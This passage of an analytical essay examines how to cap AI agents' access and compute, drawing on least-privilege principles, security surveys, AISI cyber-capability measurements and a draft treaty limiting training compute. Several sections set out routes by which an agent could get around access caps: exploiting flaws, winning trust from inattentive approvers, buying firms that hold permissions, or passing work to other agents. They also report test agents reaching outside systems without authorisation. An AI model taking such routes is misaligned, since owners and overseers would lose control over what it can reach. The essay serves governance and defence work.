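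On the other hand, an owner can withdraw access. Changing a password disables every copy of it at once, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Withdrawal doesn't undo what the holder has already done, such as stealing a customer list, and someone has to remember to do it. *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Delinea in which 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Some organisations could cancel an agent's credentials immediately but needed longer to stop a running session.

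Another security firm, Arrakis, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials. Some of these may run only once a quarter, but 44% had not run for 180 days.

### Least privilege as a cap

The standard rule for granting access is the principle of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It says that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to check when something went wrong. The rule also works as a cap on an AI agent because it applies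 regardless of the agent's goals.

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, the owner starts from no access and lists what to allow. If the owner forgets something, the agent can't do part of its job, and somebody soon complains. If the owner instead starts from full access and lists what to forbid, a forgotten item lets the agent do something it shouldn't, and nobody may notice.

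The owner of the lamp firm could apply both principles. The agent has to pay suppliers, list lamps, book couriers and answer customers, but it never has to change its own spending limit, so its bank login shouldn't allow that. The agent could also ship every parcel without seeing the customer list if it sent each order number to a label printer that looks up the address, though someone would have to build that link.

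A cap on access can often be zero, which is rarely practical for other resources. An agent that sells lamps can't run without compute, but it can still sell them without being able to change its spending limit. In the formula for a capped agent, if σ is 1 or less and the agent has none of the capped resource, its output is zero whatever else it holds. Denying access to a single system stops one kind of harm without affecting the agent's other work. This lets the owner avoid Bostrom's stunting dilemma, at least for systems that the job doesn't involve.

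Access is also the best candidate for a cap when a harm, such as emptying the firm's bank account, takes so little of other resources that capping them wouldn't prevent it. An agent without a login can't make up for the lack of one with ten thousand servers and a million dollars if the bank refuses the transfer.

The cap is much weaker when the job requires a dangerous permission, such as when an agent that pays bills has to be able to move money. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, even if it needs each permission for a good reason.

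### Breaking in

Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had found ways to get unauthorised access to every general-purpose system they had tried. Even systems designed for security had flaws, and nobody had a complete method for building large ones without them (page reproduced for a university security course in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*). An agent skilled enough to exploit such a flaw can gain access it was not granted.

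The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how fast this skill is growing. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long a human expert would take on each of a set of security tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

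These figures have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can hardly measure those models' abilities. The trend also rests on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do with more.

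The token limit matters for a cap because models get better results when they run for longer. In a separate test, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to attack small simulated company networks, and found that more would probably have helped. An agent with plenty of compute can therefore use some of it to gain access. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another in 3 of 10. Even a success rate of 3 in 10 is enough for an intruder who can try again unnoticed.

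AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models started with access to them. The tests show that a model can expand limited access, but they are weaker evidence of whether one could break into a well-defended system from outside. In 2026 several laboratories, including OpenAI, disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation. Help Net Security summarises the OpenAI case.

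If the trend holds, it gives a rough idea of how long a software lock might last. Suppose getting past the lock takes a hundred times as long as the tasks an agent can now do reliably. Agents would be able to do this in about 4.4 years if the doubling time is 8 months, or about 2.6 years if it is 4.7 months. The lock could fail much sooner if someone finds an unexpectedly easy way past it.

Defenders can also use better AI systems to find flaws and repair them before an intruder does. AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in finding flaws this way. A way into a system stops working when its owner fixes the flaw, whereas a published method for training with fewer chips keeps working. Whether skill at finding flaws makes access easier or harder to acquire therefore depends on how quickly owners make repairs, and forgotten systems may never be repaired.

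### Earning trust

Most agents don't need to break into systems, because people give them access so they can do more work. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed by the security firm Illumio said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only a quarter named an explicit list of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes this to the difficulty of saying in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and to reluctance to disrupt a useful one. Firms plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but seldom do.

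Other surveys show a similar gap between intentions and practice. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms by the password company 1Password. It reports that 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and that agents reached about twice as much data as anyone had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 94% of 202 enterprise technology and security leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege. Companies that sell security products commissioned or ran all these surveys and benefit from alarming results, so the answers are probably a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

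Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been supervising the agent instead of approving its actions in advance. Supervision works for a badly written program but is too late to stop a leak that takes seconds.

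Asking for approval doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of sessions start with the requests switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were in a test environment and may have been less careful than with their own files.

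People outside the software industry did better in an experiment with a simulated assistant, but they still approved many actions outside the assigned task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on each action separately approved 40% of the 7. They may have wanted some of these actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Excluding that call, they still approved 32% of the others, which included reading bank transactions and private messages.

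A second group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules in advance, which is close to setting a cap. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time, and they then approved 67% of the extra actions it asked about. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, so the comparison between groups is not fully reliable. But the rules can't have limited the assistant much, because most of them only postponed the decision.

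An agent can earn this kind of trust by doing good work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 57% of surveyed software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool they trusted from experience or by reputation. People are therefore likely to give agents more access as agents become more reliable, and a persuasive agent may get it sooner.

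In the same survey, 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine, and 62% said they would never let it see sensitive data. These are statements of intent, though, and 34% admitted that they had become less careful about requests over time. A firm rule is more reliable if the person the agent is helping can't change it during a task.

### Buying a way in

An agent with money can look for a business that already has the access it lacks. Many online services get permission to read their customers' files, messages or orders, and these permissions usually last until someone cancels them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes a 2025 attack involving Drift, an AI chat tool. Attackers stole the digital tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' systems and used them to take data from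 hundreds of companies. Someone who bought a company like Drift could get the same access legally.

Suppose the lamp agent buys a small company whose software prints shipping labels for 300 online shops. The software has permission to read every order in those shops, and most of the shop owners will never hear about the sale. Even if the lamp firm's owner has limited the agent's own accounts perfectly, the agent can now see the customers of 300 other firms. The separate authorisation step that Zhu and Wang proposed would help only if it covered the permissions that come with a purchase as well as the purchase itself.

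An agent may not need privileged access of its own, because it can benefit from another agent's permissions without receiving them. Help Net Security describes agents that pass a task to a second agent, which does it under its own credentials and sends back the result.

How often agents buy access is unknown, and the surveys above concern access that organisations themselves granted. Buying access is likely to work best where many firms hold similar access, as with customer data, and it works badly where a single owner has no reason to sell. The bank, for example, has no reason to sell the ability to change balances in its own records, and buying a hundred label printers would not bring the agent any closer to it.

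### Stronger and weaker locks

The three conversions work better on some kinds of access than on others. The table lists kinds of access from the easiest to replace with other resources to the hardest. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Kind of access | How an agent without it might still get in | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Password or software key | Find a copy, exploit a flaw, or ask someone who has it | Almost none |
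| Narrow software permission | Exploit a flaw, combine several permissions, or ask for more | Time to define it, and delays when the job changes |
| Key held in a physical device | Use a session that is already open, or get the holder to use the key | A person has to be present |
| Joint approval by several people | Deceive or persuade all of them, or find a route that skips approval | Delay, and several people's attention |
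| Disconnected system | Get someone to carry data or instructions in or out | The agent can't work there directly |

Passwords are convenient but vulnerable because anyone who has one can use it anywhere. Arrakis examined thousands of agents and found that 19% used keys that never expired and were stored in the agents' own settings. Narrow permissions limit what a stolen key can do, but they take more work because somebody has to decide what access each job requires and update the permissions when those requirements change. They also depend on software, so they become as vulnerable as passwords do as agents become more skilled.

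A key stored in a physical device is harder to copy than one stored in a file. The device uses the key to answer a challenge from the system without revealing it, so an agent that copies every file on the computer still doesn't have the key. If the device also requires a touch, the agent needs a person to act. The cap then depends partly on physical action, which an agent can't multiply as easily as software, though it may persuade the holder to touch the device. The touch requirement also means that work stops whenever the holder is away. An agent running overnight would have to wait until morning, or the holder would have to leave a session open, which removes much of the protection.

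Joint approval is the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. If two people hold different keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Their example was nuclear weapons, which fire only if two people both give the correct command. The benefit depends on how carefully each person checks. If two people each approved improper actions at the 40% rate of Yan's participants, and did so independently, 16% would get through. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 75% would. Two people who hear the same convincing story are also likely to make the same mistake, so the approvers' independence matters as much as how many there are.

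Yan's participants took about eight seconds on average to approve an action. At that rate, one person would need 22 hours to approve 10,000 actions a day, and joint approval would take twice as much labour. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic says that business users who switched from manual approval to its automated check produced about 25% more code changes, but those users chose to switch and may have been more productive anyway. Joint approval is therefore practical mainly for rare, serious actions, such as adding a new payee to the bank account or changing the agent's own permissions.

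Access to a disconnected system is the hardest to replace. Saltzer and Schroeder defined complete isolation as a separation that no information or control can cross. A computer with no network connection comes close to this. However skilled an agent is, it would need a person to carry something in, or a device that somebody connects by mistake. The drawback is that the agent can't do useful work there, because any link that let it help would also let it do harm. The lamp firm couldn't keep its current orders on such a machine and still ship parcels the same day.

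The firm can isolate some things with little inconvenience, though. It rarely needs its backups, so the owner could copy the records to a disk each week and unplug it. An agent that deleted everything it could reach would then destroy at most a week's work. Isolating the backups wouldn't prevent a leak, since the agent could still copy the live records.

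## What must be added to keep a single cap working

An agent has some way around any cap on chips, physical action or privileged access, so an enforcer who starts with one cap soon needs other rules to protect it. The most detailed plan for a cap and its supporting rules concerns chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the danger from such AI extreme.

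The treaty would cap everyone's training instead of one agent's. This could stop a capped agent from benefiting from uncapped laboratories' research, but only if nearly every country with enough chips took part. Scher and colleagues think that the United States would gain about six months by stopping alone. If China stopped too, without enforcement elsewhere, the two countries might gain a couple of years.

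### The parts of the agreement

The cap would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 operations DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep running those models but add no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

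Each of the other parts closes a way around this ban.

| Part | What it requires | Way around the cap that it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored sites | Owners keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site | Training in secret on chips that people already own |
| Production tracking | Inspectors follow new chips from the memory and processor factories to a declared site | Buying or making chips that nobody has counted |
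| Checks on use | Inspectors, cameras and power readings show what the chips are doing | Using declared chips for a banned training run |
| Limits on research | Governments ban work on more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better chips | Training an equally capable model with fewer operations, or on clusters too small to count |
| Enforcement abroad | Members deny chips to outsiders and may impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force | Moving the work to a country outside the agreement |

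The 16-chip figure is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Under realistic conditions they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a secret run is possible but slow. The limit on further training is easier to break, since the same chips would reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. Anyone could start from one of the many strong models whose weights are public.

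Scher and colleagues would let members buy chips fairly freely, because chips go out of date in a few years. But sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, since a country could join, build factories and then leave. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data, because training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs far faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

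The limits on research are the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview many of them, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new approach without anyone noticing.

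### Failures that nobody could undo

Barnett, one of the four people who drafted the agreement, used it as the basis for *The Closing Window*, which asks how governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. He lists 15 developments that would make it harder and rates how difficult each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
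- new methods that need far less training compute, including ways to make models more capable by running them for longer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can run and copy themselves without human help

All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Barnett's ratings for hardware are milder. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but adds that the loss could become permanent if chips spread widely enough. He rates tampering with monitoring equipment as reversible. These ratings are his own judgements, and he helped write the agreement, so they are not an outside check on it.

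Once a dangerous model has been trained, nobody can prove that its developer has deleted it. Training a large model already creates many copies on different chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a tamper-proof record of the training wouldn't prove deletion, because the developer could extract the weights from its own hardware by other means. At that point a cap on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control who ran the model.

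If Barnett is right, the order in which governments add the parts matters. They could tighten chip tracking late, at greater expense, but limiting research won't undo the publication of a method. The owner of a single agent can't control other people's research and can only plan for the cap to weaken.

### Keeping the cap on one resource

Lowering the cap is the simplest fix when the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body revise the limits as needed rather than on a schedule, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, either the United States or China could cancel the change. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes an outdated limit harder to lower. A schedule would lower the limit automatically unless the governments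 agreed to stop it.

The right rate is hard to choose. If the compute needed fell threefold a year and the enforcer lowered the limit on unmonitored clusters to match, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, this would take 14 months. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would already be hard to find, and they don't want governments to monitor home computers even if governments could. Lowering the cap on a schedule can therefore keep it working for only a few more years before it starts to affect ordinary people.

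In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators adjust the limit when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before, and keep a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. These measurements would miss methods that people kept secret. Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow only approved techniques in monitored training runs, so tests of the resulting models would provide little evidence of what a covert project could do with better techniques.

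There is also pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act from 10^25 operations to 10^26, as developers use far more compute for their largest models. That makes sense if the rule is meant to pick out the leading models, but a cap meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would have to fall.

Enforcers can also move the cap upstream to a narrower input, such as high-bandwidth memory, because a few factories are easier to watch than thousands of data centres. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. But an upstream cap doesn't limit chips that already exist. New chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. An upstream cap also needs the supply chain to stay narrow, so Barnett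 wants governments to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Buyers who lose access have a reason to develop their own supply, as with rare earths. The agreement reduces that incentive by letting members buy chips.

Counting rented compute requires records of each customer's use. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. This could work well within one provider, but customers can split their work among several, so the providers would have to share their totals.

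Tracking individual chips would make smuggling harder. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Barnett recommends that new chips work only if they can securely report where they are, because a tracking device that the owner can turn off proves little. Such reports might have helped trace the roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. The reports would not cover older chips that lack the device, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what.

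A meter inside the chip could count its operations. Ansari describes a design that would take up less than 1% of an H100's circuitry, but reports that nobody had built a working prototype of such a system. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four. A hundredfold margin would run out before deployment was complete, even if the compute needed for a task fell only threefold a year.

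### Adding a second cap

Capping several resources at once is already practical for small jobs. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan propose giving an AI agent a separate budget for each resource it uses in a task. Their examples include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 web searches, 300 seconds of computing time and $5. The task ends if the agent exhausts any one budget, so it can't continue by using more of the others. An agent that delegates work has to share its budget with its helpers, which means it can't get a larger total by creating more of them.

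Ye and Tan describe two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. In their experiments, budgets reduced token use by 90% in repetitive work, and groups of agents never exceeded their total budget. These results are good evidence that budgets prevent waste, but weaker evidence that they would limit an agent trying to get around them, for example by persuading an agent outside the contract to do some of the work for free.

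The scheme is feasible because the tasks are short and software already counts everything on the list. The lamp firm's agent also has customers' goodwill, a helpful warehouse manager and credit from suppliers, and no program reliably counts those. The owner would have to find each one and decide how to measure it.

A second cap reduces an agent's usefulness much less if it covers something the job doesn't need. Suppose a company uses an agent to design drugs, which takes a lot of compute. A tight cap on compute would make the agent useless, but the company could leave its compute alone and deny it accounts for ordering materials or contacting outside laboratories. The agent would still be good at designing molecules, but a person would have to act on the designs. This safeguard works only if that person notices when a design is dangerous.

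The value of a second cap also depends on whether one working cap is enough. If a harm requires both materials and an outside account, denying either prevents it. Two caps that fail independently and each hold 90% of the time would then both fail only 1% of the time. But if an agent could cause the harm by any of five separate routes, all five caps would have to hold, and five such caps would do so only 59% of the time. Most parts of Scher and colleagues' agreement close separate routes, so hidden chips or a much more efficient training method might defeat it even if everything else worked. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their combination of hardware limits, tracking and law to a tripod, which is likely to collapse if it loses a leg.

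### Whether the additions concede the objection

The case for a chokepoint was that an enforcer could cap only the one resource that is hard to get by converting others. A critic could say that the agreement abandons this idea, because it starts with a limit on training compute and ends up regulating factories, research, publishing and exports. If a single cap needs all that, it is really a cap on many things, and the original objection was correct.

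When σ is below 1, the ceiling on a capped agent's output is proportional to B·x, where x is the amount of the capped resource and B is its efficiency. Monitoring sites, tracking production and counting rented chips all make sure that x is what the enforcer thinks it is. Any cap needs enforcement, so these measures don't support the critic's objection. The limits on research do support it, because they hold down B rather than x. People can use money and labour to develop better methods, which raise output as extra chips would. Scher and colleagues accept this, and argue that if governments limited only compute or only algorithms, AI would keep improving through the other.

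For compute, the objection is partly right. A lasting cap has to cover knowledge as well, which is much harder to measure or take back than chips. The agent's other resources, z, can stay uncapped if σ is below 1, because they can't raise the ceiling unless they are used to increase B or x. If σ is 1 or more, the enforcer would have to cap z too, which means capping everything. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1, so it is still unclear how far the critic is right.

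Defenders can also argue that a few rules around one resource are simpler than a limit on everything. This is true of the hardware rules, which rely mainly on four numbers (10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 16), while the forum proposal to cap every kind of resource has several thousand limits. The research rules are also fewer than a cap on everything would need, but they have no such numbers and may take no less judgement. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a better way to train a medical model was also a better way to train a general one. Scher and colleagues would allow research on particular applications and have a committee decide what qualifies.

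A second defence is that a delay is worth having even if the cap eventually fails. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they want an agreement that could last for decades. The value of a delay depends on people using the time, for instance to repair weak computer systems or learn how to test models properly.

A delay can also make the failure more abrupt. The agreement lets factories keep making chips so that people can run existing models, so a country that broke it would already have the hardware for a large training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that building this hardware might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They would keep the chips for their ordinary uses but let the coalition limit annual production. Similarly, if a single agent keeps gathering other resources while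 it is short of chips, each extra chip will be more useful to it when the cap fails.

### What the additions cost

The first drawback is that the agreement would restrict harmless work. Nobody could train a new general model the size of DeepSeek's V3, whatever its purpose, unless officials granted an exception. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The ban on designing more efficient chips would affect every user of AI chips, including those who only want to run existing models with less electricity. Universities with more than 16 H100s might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, a burden that would grow each time the limit fell. Scher and colleagues consider this arrangement a mild burden because many customers already rent computers that way.

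A chokepoint also gives power to whoever controls it. The agreement's governing council would begin with the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10^22 operations, so a French company could train a medium-sized model only if Washington and Beijing both agreed. The technical body would also see the company's code and data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, while others will mostly see two governments gaining control over an important industry.

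Caps on individual agents create the same problem on a smaller scale. A cloud provider that enforces limits for its customers learns how much each of them uses and can cut any of them off. If the provider also sells AI agents, it can be strict with competitors and lenient with itself.

Finally, a cap can create false confidence. If the compute needed for a dangerous task falls below a fixed cap, the cap no longer limits the agent, yet inspectors would keep reporting full compliance. Barnett warns that nobody knows how to identify the point of no return in advance, and that governments may recognise it only after they have passed it. Present rules offer even less warning. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports of how much compute they used, with no independent technical check.

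An enforcer could test the cap by asking a trusted team to build something dangerous within it. If the team succeeded, the cap would be too loose. This is a sensible precaution for an ordinary agent. The lamp firm's owner, for example, could hire someone to try to overspend the budget. Testing is much harder for AI training, because a realistic test would require the team to look for more efficient methods, which is research the agreement bans. The team would have to work in secret, and a leak could weaken the cap for everyone.
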